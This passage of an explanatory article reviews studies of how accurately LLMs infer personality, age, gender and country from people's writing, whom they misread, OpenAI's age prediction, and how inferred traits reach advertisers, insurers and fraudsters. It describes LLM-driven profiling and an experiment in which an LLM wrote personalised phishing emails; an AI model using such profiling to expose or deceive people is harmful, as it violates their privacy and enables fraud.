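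Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, found that LLMs' personality scores correlated only weakly with people's self-reports. They collected 555 interviews in which American adults talked about recent experiences, and had four LLMs score the 518 transcripts that came with complete questionnaires. No correlation exceeded 0.27, and some were negative. On the statement "is outgoing, sociable", every model's ratings had a slight negative correlation with people's own answers. The scores were more consistent than accurate. When GPT-4.1 Mini rated the same transcripts three times, its conscientiousness scores barely changed, but they correlated with self-report at only 0.25.

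### Checks other than the person's own answers

*Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan press release about Wright's study, reports that the AI scores often matched people's self-ratings better than ratings from friends or family do. The release also acknowledges that the study didn't test the models against friends or family. The researchers instead compared their correlations with typical figures from other research, and their two samples totaled just over 160 people.

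Even if the comparison holds, it doesn't show that an LLM knows people better than their friends do. A diary and a questionnaire are both the person's own account. A friend may disagree with the questionnaire because they have noticed something the person hasn't, and scoring friends against the questionnaire treats that insight as an error.

*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an experiment that compared people with GPT-4 at judging personality. Each of the 155 Czech participants wrote four short letters, including a complaint and an apology. Their partners and two outside readers rated their personalities. According to the paper, both the partners and the readers consistently did better than GPT-4.

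Wright and colleagues found that the LLM scores predicted daily behaviour and mental health. According to the University of Michigan release, these outcomes included emotions, stress, social behaviour and whether people had received a diagnosis or sought treatment. This is useful evidence, although a diary entry is likely to mention how stressful the day was and who was there.

A clinician's judgment is a more independent check. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) used six LLMs to score psychiatric symptoms from the video diaries of 108 people, whom trainee clinical psychologists had also interviewed. The models' scores for negative emotion, which is close to neuroticism, correlated with the interviewers' ratings at 0.54. For antagonism, roughly the low end of agreeableness, the correlation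 was below 0.15. People's own daily reports of antagonism matched the interviews no better, so the interviews may be part of the problem. The researchers also point out that people don't spontaneously describe their more immoral or impulsive behaviour when they talk about their day, so a program may have little evidence of it.

### Why the results disagree

The removal of function words from the transcripts is probably not the main reason for the low accuracy in the interview study. Zhu and colleagues had stripped out punctuation and common function words, which earlier research had found helpful for detecting neuroticism. But the same team later gave GPT-5 mini the transcripts in conversational form, with the interviewers' questions included, and the best correlation from instructions alone was 0.16 (*Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu,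 Maharjan and colleagues, 2026).

Length doesn't explain the gap either, since the interviews averaged 2,955 words and the video diaries totaled about 1,800 (120 words a day for 15 days). Very short texts do reveal little. In an early version of the interview study, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), most correlations were below 0.06 when the model received only about the first 100 words of a transcript. They peaked at 0.22 with about 1,000 words, and the full transcript didn't improve on that. Peters and Matz likewise found that most correlations were close to their maximum well before the 200th status update.

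What the writer was asked to talk about seems to matter much more. The chatbot experiment is the best evidence, because people were assigned to chatbots at random, and the average correlation rose almost fourfold when the chatbot looked for signs of personality. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) likewise found that questions designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than general ones, because the written answers contained more information about that trait. The people keeping diaries were asked to say what happened, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt, which is roughly what a psychologist would want to know. The firefighters were interviewed about frightening incidents and how they coped, so their answers may contain very little information about, for example,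 whether they like art.

Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short guided conversations with each of 33 people and obtained correlations of 0.38 to 0.58. One question was whether, after a long, exhausting day, the person would rather be alone or call a friend. Asking this is closer to giving someone an extraversion questionnaire than to inferring their personality. The sample is also so small that a measured correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64.

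Timing may also have helped the diary studies. Ringwald and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between the LLMs' scores and the symptoms people reported on the same days, but only 0.28 with a questionnaire from the start of the study. The diaries and daily reports covered the same two weeks or so, so an unusually bad week would show up in both. The 0.28 figure seems more relevant to someone who wants to know what a person is generally like, and it is close to what LLMs achieve with Facebook posts.

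Accuracy can also vary with training. In their 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, training it further on transcripts paired with questionnaire scores from four-fifths of the participants, and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, the correlation was 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. The correlation for openness stayed slightly negative, and for extraversion it was 0.39 in one run and 0.17 in the other, with identical settings.

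A correlation of 0.72 is almost twice the average that Park and colleagues found with 66,732 people, and there are reasons to doubt that the model had learned to infer personality this well. The participants came from five separate studies, one each of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people who had suffered injuries or other trauma, first-year students and other local adults, and the interview questions differed between studies. If firefighters, for example, rated themselves as much more conscientious than students did, a model could score well just by telling the two groups apart.

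A simpler program that the team trained on the same interviews strengthens this suspicion. It reached 0.58 for conscientiousness after training on only 82 people, and did worse when trained on all 414. It could easily have learned how firefighters talk from 82 interviews, which seem far too few for learning how conscientious people talk. The results also seem fragile, because the same kind of program had stayed below 0.26 on the same 518 interviews in *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), which used the same OpenAI tool to turn text into numbers. A test that kept each of the five groups separate would settle much of this uncertainty.

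Training does help in other data. Chawota and colleagues, using a large sample, also found that fine-tuned models were the most accurate and untrained ones the least. When they trained models to predict how evaluators rated the written answers, rather than how the writers rated their own personalities, the correlations averaged 0.83. The models could evidently reproduce a reader's impression of a text. The text was less closely related to the writer's view of themselves, and a more capable model may not be able to overcome much of that limitation. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do somewhat better.

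### How an unreliable questionnaire caps the correlation

Some of the variation comes from the questionnaires, since an unreliable one limits even a perfect program. Inconsistency in the program's own scores lowers the correlation too. The standard formula is

observed r = underlying r × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the program's scores)

The underlying *r* is the correlation that researchers would find if both measures were free of random error. If the underlying *r* and the program's reliability are both 1, the observed correlation equals the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, which is the highest it can be.

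Marengo and colleagues measured the personalities of 1,214 people with a questionnaire that had only two questions per trait. Its reliability ranged from 0.70 for extraversion down to 0.32 for agreeableness. Even perfect predictions of how agreeable each person was would therefore have had a correlation of only about 0.57 (√0.32) with the questionnaire scores.

Researchers can estimate the correlation that a perfectly reliable questionnaire would have shown by dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling. For openness, the reliability was 0.42 and the ceiling 0.65, so the observed correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.20/0.65, or 0.31. Across the five traits, the corrected correlations range from 0.18 to 0.31. Marengo and colleagues caution that two-question scales tend to score low on this measure of reliability whatever their quality, in which case the correction is too large.

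The questionnaire may therefore explain much of the gap between the Italian results and those of Peters and Matz, who used 100 questions. It can't explain the interview results. The ten-question form used there had reliabilities of 0.43 to 0.69, which would make a real correlation look smaller, but correlations near zero would still be too small to be useful after correcting for this.

### From a correlation to a right or wrong label

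A correlation doesn't directly say how often a program is right. Suppose that a program labels each person as above or below the median, the score that half the population exceeds. If the inferred scores and the questionnaire scores together follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the chance that a person placed above the median truly is above it is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the angle in radians. "Truly" here means according to the questionnaire.

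The formula comes from geometry. Each person is a point on a graph, with the inferred score running from left to right and the part of the questionnaire score that the program can't predict running from bottom to top. With suitable scaling, the points form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction from its centre. The people the program places above the median fill the right half of the cloud. Those who truly are above it fill another half, tilted from the right half by the angle whose cosine is *r*. At *r* = 0.5 the angle is 60 degrees, so the two halves overlap across 120 of 180 degrees, and the program is right two-thirds of the time. At *r* = 0 the angle is 90 degrees, and the program is right half the time.

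| Result | r | Chance that "above the median" is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as a plain assistant (Peters and colleagues) | 0.12 | 54% |
| GPT-4 getting acquainted (Peters and colleagues) | 0.22 | 57% |
| GPT-4 on Facebook updates (Peters and Matz) | 0.31 | 60% |
| GPT-4 covertly assessing the user (Peters and colleagues) | 0.44 | 65% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, conscientiousness only (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.72 | 76% |

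The formula also resolves some apparent disagreement between studies. Many computer scientists convert questionnaire scores to "high" or "low" and report the percentage a program classifies correctly. Di Cursi and colleagues report that the best results from older programs on the student essays were about 55% to 65%. For a split at the median, these percentages correspond to correlations of about 0.16 to 0.45. A paper that reports a disappointing 60% accuracy and one that reports a moderate correlation of 0.3 may therefore describe programs that predict personality equally well.

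Di Cursi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four small open models on essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts, and concluded that no set-up was consistently reliable. The test was harsh, partly because half of the Reddit posts had about 25 words or fewer. In the simpler of their two prompts, the researchers also told the models to judge whether the text expressed a trait and not to evaluate the person, although the correct answers came from questionnaires about the person. A model that followed this instruction would misjudge an anxious person who wrote a calm post about bicycle repair.

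Splitting people into two groups also discards information, since someone just above the cut-off gets the same label as the most extraverted person in the sample. Unequal groups can inflate accuracy just as they inflate F1. Only 2,512 of the 14,221 Reddit posts were labelled "conscientious", so a model that always answered "no" would be right 82% of the time.

### Errors by gender and age

In the Facebook study, women rated themselves higher than men did on agreeableness and neuroticism. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated women higher than men on every trait except neuroticism, where their ratings did not differ significantly by gender. Both models' errors were larger for men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, while GPT-4's errors on extraversion were larger for women.

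The correlations, however, were about the same within each gender, so the models ranked women among women about as well as they ranked men among men. But they placed one group too high or too low relative to the other. A campaign that picked everyone above a fixed agreeableness score would pick too many women, while one that picked the top tenth of each gender would avoid this problem.

There is little evidence on age. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness and smaller ones on agreeableness, while GPT-4 showed no difference. But the average user was 24, and "older" meant only the older half of the sample, so the result provides almost no evidence about people in their sixties. In the chatbot experiment, which had a broader sample with an average age of 38, Peters and colleagues found few differences by gender, age, race, education or income. They call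 these findings preliminary because the groups were small. Wright and colleagues do not break down their favourable results by age, gender or race.

### Judging one person and sorting a million

At *r* = 0.3, a program that places someone above or below the median is wrong about four times in ten. Knowing the inferred score narrows the likely range of their questionnaire score by only about 5%. Such scores are a poor basis for any decision about an individual. Matšenas and colleagues suggest that conversational assessment could complement or partly replace questionnaires in hiring and dating, but their correlation of 0.38 for agreeableness implies that the program would put nearly two in five applicants on the wrong side of the median. Zhu and colleagues more sensibly advise against using their models in high-stakes decisions without proper validation and human review.

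The same correlation can be useful to someone who targets many people at once. Suppose a company sells something people tend to buy on impulse, and wants to reach the least conscientious tenth of a million users. If it picks 100,000 at random, about 10,000 will belong to that tenth. If it picks the 100,000 with the lowest inferred scores at *r* = 0.3, about 22,000 will, more than twice as many. Individual errors largely cancel out over so many people, so the group it picks will be about half a standard deviation less conscientious than average. This calculation doesn't establish whether such people respond differently to an advertisement.

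The other 78,000 don't belong to the least conscientious tenth. If the company only shows them an advertisement, its mistakes cost it little and may do them no harm. If a letting agency used the same list to turn away tenants, it would reject 78,000 people for a trait they don't have to that degree.

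## How accurate inferences of age, gender and other facts are, and whom they misread

Age is much easier to check than personality. A passport can confirm it, so researchers who infer ages from text can count their errors. Country of residence is nearly as easy to check. Checking other facts depends more on what people report. Someone's own answer is usually the best evidence of their religion or gender, and people may misstate their income or prefer not to reveal how they voted.

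Even a good measure of overall accuracy may not show which people a program misjudges. The program can be right about most people and still be wrong about everyone in a small group. One large test on real chat histories produced nearly this result.

### What 1,057 chat histories gave away

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid people on the crowdwork site Clickworker to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. Their main analysis covers 1,057 users: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. The donors knew the research was about what AI systems can infer from these histories. They gave their age and country in a survey, and Clickworker supplied their gender, which it records only as male or female.

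The donors often disclosed personal information outright. Llama 3.3 70B, an open LLM, marked 34.5% of 1.24 million messages as containing it, and half of the users had sent such a message within the first 14% of their history. The share of marked messages may be too high, because the researchers told the model to assume that whatever people asked about applied to them. Only 1.5% of the marked messages were mainly about the user's age, and 0.3% were mainly about gender.

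Zaman and Garimella wanted to test whether the model could infer traits that users hadn't stated, so they had the same model find and remove every message in which users described themselves, such as "I am 25" or "As a mother". They then gave it the rest of each user's history and asked for the user's age bracket, gender and country, with a short explanation before each answer. The model had to choose from four age brackets and two genders, but it could name any country.

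This filter left some very strong clues in place. Someone who writes to ChatGPT in Portuguese is much more likely to live in Brazil than in the other three countries. Portuguese can also reveal a writer's gender, since a woman normally says "obrigada" for "thank you" and a man "obrigado". Place names may have remained too, because the paper's introduction describes removing them but its methods section describes using the name-finding program only to count disclosures. At least some of the correct guesses about country may therefore have required very little inference.

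The researchers report a weighted F1 score for each fact, which is the average of the F1 scores for each group, such as women or Nigerians, with larger groups counting for more. They compare the LLM with two baselines, one that always guesses the most common group and a conventional classifier trained on the word frequencies, topics and style of some of these users and tested on the rest.

| Fact | Commonest group | Trained classifier | LLM |
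|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The LLM was far better than the classifier at identifying countries, even though the classifier only had to choose among four. It was barely better on age. Its gender score of 0.76 means it was right for 76% of the users, but 66% of them were men, so guessing "man" every time would have been right for 66%. If its error rates for men and for women had stayed the same in a group that was half women, it would have been right about 70% of the time.

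These scores are well below the 98% for sex and 78% for age that GPT-4 achieved on Reddit comments in Staab and colleagues' study. GPT-4 and Llama are different models, but the Reddit test was also easier because it used forums where people reveal personal details, and its headline scores left out facts that human readers could not work out with some certainty. The ChatGPT test included everyone, even people whose messages contained little evidence, so it is probably a better guide to how accurately a profiler would judge an ordinary user.

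The age brackets also make the result hard to compare with others. Taking a 25-year-old for 24 counts as an error, but taking a 34-year-old for 25 counts as a success. Zaman and Garimella had the users' exact ages but did not calculate how many years off the guesses were.

### How much history the model needed

Zaman and Garimella made each guess 20 times, starting with the first 5% of a person's messages and adding 5% each time. They then looked for the point from which the guess stayed right. The median was 5%, the smallest share they tested, for both country and gender, and 70% for age.

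Those medians leave out everyone whom the model got wrong in the end. The accuracy for all users gives a fuller picture.

| Fact | First 5% of history | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 59% | 81% |
| Gender | 73% | 76% |
| Age bracket | 43% | 52% |

Using people's full message histories instead of 5% of them improved accuracy for gender by only three percentage points. The histories averaged very roughly 1,000 messages, so 5% of an average history would be about 50 messages. Collecting more than that does little to help a profiler guess gender, and users get little protection from deleting most of a long history.

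More text sometimes made the guesses worse. The model correctly placed 94% of the Brazilians after reading a quarter of their history, but only 81% after reading all of it. This drop is odd if, as the researchers argue, no other clue can override Portuguese. Longer histories may contain more English, for example in questions about work or code, but the researchers did not test this.

### Chat histories compared with search records

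Zaman and Garimella also had records of Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing for 212 of the Indian users. They asked the model to infer six facts from each source and again scored its answers by weighted F1.

| Fact | YouTube viewing | YouTube searches | Google searches | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Education | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
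| Vote in 2024 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Gender | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Religion | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Monthly income | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

ChatGPT histories were the best source for inferring age, education and voting, and search records were the best for the other three traits. Some searches make a trait easy to infer. Someone who looks up "namaz ka tarika", or how to perform Muslim prayers, is probably Muslim. Income is harder to infer, because rich people also search for cheap, ordinary things, while students look up expensive products and the careers they hope to have.

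The high scores in this table are less impressive than they look. Of the 212 users, 174 were men, so always answering "male" would score 0.74 for gender. If four-fifths of the users were Hindu, roughly the share in India, always answering "Hindu" would score 0.71 for religion, the same as the model scored with the ChatGPT histories. The comparison does support the paper's more modest claim that a chat history is about as useful to a profiler as a search history, which advertisers have used for two decades.

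### Whom the model misread

Broken down by group, the results for the 1,057 users look very different from the overall scores.

| Group | Users | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0% |
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
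| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |

The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, or 46%, and gave no usable answer for another 14. It labelled 56 of the 697 men as women, or 8%.

The model identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over from their chat histories. They made up less than 6% of the group, so even if it had identified them all, they would have contributed less than 0.06 to the weighted score for age. Counting the four age brackets equally gives a score of 0.38 instead of 0.51. The model also identified none of the 18 oldest Indian users from their search or viewing records.

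The model assigned the wrong country, or none, to about a quarter of the Nigerians and nearly half of the Pakistanis, roughly 140 people. Zaman and Garimella at one point describe all of them as misplaced in the United States or Britain, but by their own figures the model named those countries only 113 times, across users from all four countries. It also wrongly labelled about 60 people as Indian. Many of these were probably Pakistanis, since Hindi and Urdu are very similar, especially when typed in Latin letters. Still, the United States and Britain made up 113 of the model's 124 guesses outside the four countries.

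### Four stereotypes

To find out why the errors followed this pattern, the researchers read 600 of the model's explanations, 200 for each fact, and found four recurring assumptions.

- Technical topics suggest a man. Questions about Linux, programming, cybersecurity or finance led the model to answer "male".
- Technical skill suggests a Westerner. The model cited Nigerian and Pakistani professionals' advanced skills as a reason to place them in the United States or Britain.
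- Fluent English suggests an American, unless local slang or a currency points elsewhere.
- Contemporary interests suggest a young person. The model put users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in younger brackets.

An LLM's explanation isn't always the real reason for its answer, so these statements are not conclusive. The gender errors fit them, because the model mistook women for men much more often than men for women. The age errors fit them less well. The model missed every user aged 45 or over, but it also failed to identify about 120 of the 389 youngest users, for whom any wrong bracket is an older one. A stronger test would be to replace only the Linux questions in a woman's history with questions about gardening and check whether the model's answer changed.

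A statistically sound assumption can still produce errors that fall very unevenly across groups. Suppose 80 of every 100 people who ask about Linux are men, and a program has no other information about them. It will make the fewest mistakes by labeling everyone male, which is right for all 80 men and wrong for all 20 women. A small difference between the groups in what people ask about can therefore become a very large difference in who gets misread, even if the program uses the true proportions.

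The instructions made this worse by requiring the model to answer "male" or "female", with no way to express doubt. A more careful profiler could ask for a probability. A program that reported an 80% chance of being male for all 100 people would at least not present the 20 women as certainly male.

The model made the assumption about English partly because it wasn't told that the users came from only four countries. English is the official language of Nigeria, but a program given good English and no other clue may reasonably guess a country with far more native speakers. A company that already knew the user's approximate location from their internet connection would rarely make this mistake, but knowing the location would not help it infer gender.

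The sizes of these errors apply to one model and a rather unusual group. Clickworker's users tend to be younger, better at English and more comfortable with technology than most people in their countries. A newer model might rely less on such assumptions.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model to estimate, from people's use of ChatGPT, whether each account on its consumer plans belongs to someone under 18 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). If the user is probably under 18, ChatGPT restricts content including sexual, romantic and violent roleplay, graphic violence, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. OpenAI also applies these restrictions when it is unsure of the user's age or has too little information.

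Text is only one of the signals that ChatGPT's age prediction system uses. The January announcement listed the age of the account, the user's usual active hours, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics people discuss. OpenAI doesn't give the weight of each signal on either page, so the system's successes and failures are not direct evidence of how well age can be inferred from writing. The system might classify a 15-year-old who uses a new account every weekday at four in the afternoon as a teenager without analysing the conversation.

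An inference can also be wrong because the signals came from someone else. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* points out that a child who uses a shared family computer may be given an adult's profile, and that the system would then estimate the wrong age with high confidence.

The main public figure for the errors of OpenAI's age-prediction system comes from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the system at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. Applied to the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week, that rate would mean about 12 million people misclassified. The true number could be lower, since those who give their real age at sign-up don't depend on the prediction. OpenAI told the *Journal* that the system performed to industry standards and that no such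 system would ever be foolproof.

The error mattered because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the company's council of wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, partly because minors would find ways to access it. OpenAI postponed the mode indefinitely in March 2026, citing other priorities.

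TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes early cases in which ChatGPT mistook adults, including paying subscribers, for teenagers and put them in the version for teenagers. They can get out by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI states that Persona deletes these within seven days, and that OpenAI itself receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Some users still objected, and one wrote on Reddit that they would cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

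### After ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's age prediction began to matter more on 18 August 2026, when the company launched a version of ChatGPT with separate features and restrictions for users aged 13 to 17. Anyone the system estimates to be under 18 gets this version automatically, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It encourages students to work through problems instead of just getting answers, and the chatbot is not supposed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. The estimate can override the birthdate in someone's profile, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

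OpenAI can also reclassify an account later, so someone who has used the adult version for months may learn by email that they now have the version for teenagers. If they prove that they are an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting their age.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media group Common Sense Media, tested whether the system would notice teenagers who had registered as adults. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reports that the institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts over a week, writing about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to the version for teenagers, even after the testers repeatedly said they were 13 and the chatbot replied, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing."

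The last part of this test no longer tested inference, because the testers had disclosed their age. The model that writes the replies had evidently processed the statement, but the separate system that classifies accounts did not act on it during the test. A company's system may therefore fail to identify a teenager even when its LLM can.

The test doesn't give a miss rate comparable with the 12%. The testers imitated teenagers in what they wrote, but perhaps not in when or how they used the accounts. If they worked office hours on school days, for example, the time of day would have suggested an adult. The system may also need more than a week of evidence. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* adds that ChatGPT never asked the testers to verify their age, so nothing else caught the false birthdates. A real teenager who registers as an adult would therefore go without the protections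 for at least a week, and possibly much longer.

### Why a third of the flagged accounts could belong to adults

A small error rate among adults can wrongly flag a large number of people, because most users are adults. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 1 billion people a week. If about 100 million of them are under 18, roughly one user in ten is a minor.

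In a hypothetical group of 1,000 accounts, 100 belong to minors. The system misses 12% of the minors, as in the *Journal*'s report, and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, a rate assumed for this example.

| | Flagged as under 18 | Treated as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Adults | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 133 | 867 | 1,000 |

Of the 133 flagged accounts, 45 (about a third) belong to adults. Yet the system classifies 943 of the 1,000 accounts correctly, for an overall accuracy of 94%. A system that treated everybody as an adult would protect no one but would still be 90% accurate.

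The general formula for the share of flagged accounts that belong to adults is

adult share = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p]

where *p* is the proportion of minors among all users, *m* is the share of minors that the system misses, and *f* is the share of adults that it wrongly flags. The result depends heavily on *f*. At 1%, adults would make up only 9% of the flagged accounts, while at 10% they would make up just over half. It also depends on who uses the service. If the same system with its 5% false-alarm rate ran on accounting software where only one user in a hundred was a minor, about 85% of the people it flagged would be adults.

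OpenAI's policy for uncertain cases is to flag accounts on weaker evidence, which can reduce the number of missed minors but misclassifies more adults. Suppose a lower threshold cut the misses from 12 to 5 but doubled the false alarms from 45 to 90. The system would protect seven more minors and restrict 45 more adults. This may well be worthwhile if the adults lose only some roleplay and can verify their age in a few minutes. It looks worse for an adult who has no suitable identity document, or who had been discussing a subject that the restricted version avoids.

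False alarms are probably more common for some adults than for others. A 30-year-old who asks for help with school algebra for night classes, or a parent who uses ChatGPT for a child's homework, may be more likely than other adults to be mistaken for a teenager. But there are no public figures on which adults the system misreads, and the Llama results can't be used instead, because OpenAI uses different signals to answer a different question.

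### Exposure and misreading

Trait inference can harm people whether the guess is right or wrong, which Zaman and Garimella call an asymmetric double harm. People who fit the model's assumptions lose their privacy, while the model misrepresents people who don't, such as a female software engineer in Pakistan.

A correct guess exposes someone only as far as it tells the profiler something new. Before reading any messages, a profiler who knew the make-up of this group could say that each user had a 66% chance of being a man. When the model answered "male", that chance rose to 79%, a fairly small gain. When it answered "female", the chance that the user was a woman rose from 34% to 76%. The women whom the model correctly identified therefore lost more privacy than the men, even though it identified the men far more often. Guesses about country revealed even more, with the model right 99% of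 the time when it answered "Nigeria".

Inferences about the same person can be right for some traits and wrong for others. A female engineer in Pakistan might be correctly identified as 25 to 34 years old but misidentified as an American man. She would lose some privacy through the correct guess, and might miss opportunities meant for women or for people in Pakistan because of the wrong ones.

The harm from a correct guess depends on the fact and on who learns it. A teenager whom OpenAI correctly flags as a minor loses some privacy but gains the protections for minors. If a hostile government correctly infers a user's religion, that user may be in danger. A wrong guess can be just as harmful, since the government may treat someone it mistakes for a member of a persecuted minority the same way it treats real members.

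More accurate models would do less harm by misreading people but would expose more of their private information. When Llama wrongly places the engineer in the United States, her real location stays private, but a better model would reveal it. People who want to correct a wrong guess may also have to reveal more than those whom the program read correctly. Adults mistaken for teenagers, for example, send Persona a selfie to leave the version for teenagers. They at least receive an email and can object. Someone whom a stranger profiles from a published collection of chat logs will probably never learn what the program concluded.

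## How inferred traits reach advertisers, campaigns and others without the person's agreement

An inferred trait affects someone only once it reaches a person or company that will act on it. Anyone can collect public posts. A social media company can also analyse private ones, and a chatbot company holds conversations that the user may never have shown to anyone else. Some people click through a permission screen before being profiled, while others never hear about the profiling.

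### Public writing

In November 2016 the British car insurer Admiral prepared to offer first-time car owners a discount that depended on their Facebook posts and likes. Graham Ruddick of the *Guardian* reported that Admiral's program would look for signs of conscientiousness, such as short, concrete sentences, lists, and plans to meet friends at a definite time and place instead of "tonight". It would treat frequent exclamation marks, or the use of "always" and "never" instead of "maybe", as signs of overconfidence.

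Admiral planned to ask applicants to log in through Facebook and give permission, and it promised that nobody would pay more because of their posts. Still, a young driver who refused would have paid more than an identical driver who agreed and got the discount. Facebook blocked the plan hours before the launch because its rules forbade companies to use its data for decisions about eligibility. The case shows that an insurer wanted to use personality to set prices, but no customer ever got a different price because of it. If Admiral's program had been about as accurate as those researchers have tested on Facebook posts, it would also have misjudged many applicants' conscientiousness.

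Other companies have sold tools that let customers profile strangers without contacting them. Crystal, which started in 2015, generates a personality profile from what someone has published, such as a LinkedIn page, and advises the customer (often a salesperson) how to word an email to that person. IBM sold a more general tool, Personality Insights, until 2021. Customers supplied someone's tweets or other writing and received Big Five scores.

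It is documented that these products existed and had customers, but much less clear how well they worked on a typical stranger. A LinkedIn page may contain only a few dozen words of its owner's own prose, and very short texts reveal little about personality. A salesperson who wants such a profile no longer needs a special product, since any general-purpose LLM will produce one from pasted text.

### Personalised fraud

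Fraudsters can use public writing in the same way as salespeople. Phishing messages trick people into clicking a harmful link or handing over a password, and "spear phishing" messages are written for one particular person. Researching a target used to take time, so most people received only generic messages. LLMs make that research quick. In 2023 Julian Hazell used OpenAI's models to write personalised messages for more than 600 British members of parliament from public biographical information. He wanted to show how little each message would cost, and did not send any.

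In 2024, Fredrik Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues tested personalized phishing emails on 101 volunteers. An LLM searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the participants. Of the people who received the automated emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. In a control group that received an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked the link.

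The gap between 54% and 12% probably overstates the effect of the profiles, because the two kinds of email also differed in writing quality. A fairer comparison would have used a well-written email with no personal details. The profiles consisted largely of facts that people had disclosed online, such as their employer and current projects, and a fraudster who has those facts may have little use for a neuroticism score. The experiment is good evidence that LLMs can profile people for fraud, but it is harder to establish how often criminals use them this way, because victims see only the finished message.

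### Facebook's document on teenagers' emotions

A platform can analyse everything its users write, including posts that only their friends can see. In May 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked 23-page document that two Facebook executives in Australia had prepared for a bank. According to the newspaper, they wrote that Facebook could tell from posts, photos and other activity when young people felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or like "a failure". The document covered 6.4 million school pupils, students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand, some as young as 14.

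Feeling useless on a particular day is a passing state, so this was not strictly trait inference. The commercial logic is similar, though, and arguably more worrying, because an advertiser could reach someone when they felt worst.

Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the analysis used anonymous and aggregated data, and that nobody had used it to target advertisements. It also admitted that the research hadn't gone through its usual review, and nobody suggests that the teenagers studied knew about it. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company had identified when teenagers felt worthless and had shared this with advertisers. Meta, as the company is now called, rejected her testimony as false. The document is solid evidence that Facebook staff advertised the ability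 to a client, but the evidence that advertisers used it is her testimony alone, which the company disputes.

### Cambridge Analytica

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's profiles included Big Five personality scores, which came mainly from "likes" and hardly at all from text. People still often cite the company as proof that campaigns can infer voters' personalities from what they write.

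The data came through Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, whose Facebook app paid people to fill in a personality questionnaire. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), 250,000 to 270,000 Americans used the app. It also collected data about tens of millions of their Facebook friends, which Facebook then allowed. Facebook later estimated that the app had obtained data on up to 87 million people worldwide.

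Kogan's company had questionnaire scores only for the people who used the app. An algorithm learned from those users' data which liked pages went with which scores, much as the age model described earlier learned a weight for each word. The company then used what the algorithm had learned to estimate the friends' scores from their likes, and matched the scores to US voter records. A small number of app users also gave access to their posts and messages, but the personality scores didn't depend on these.

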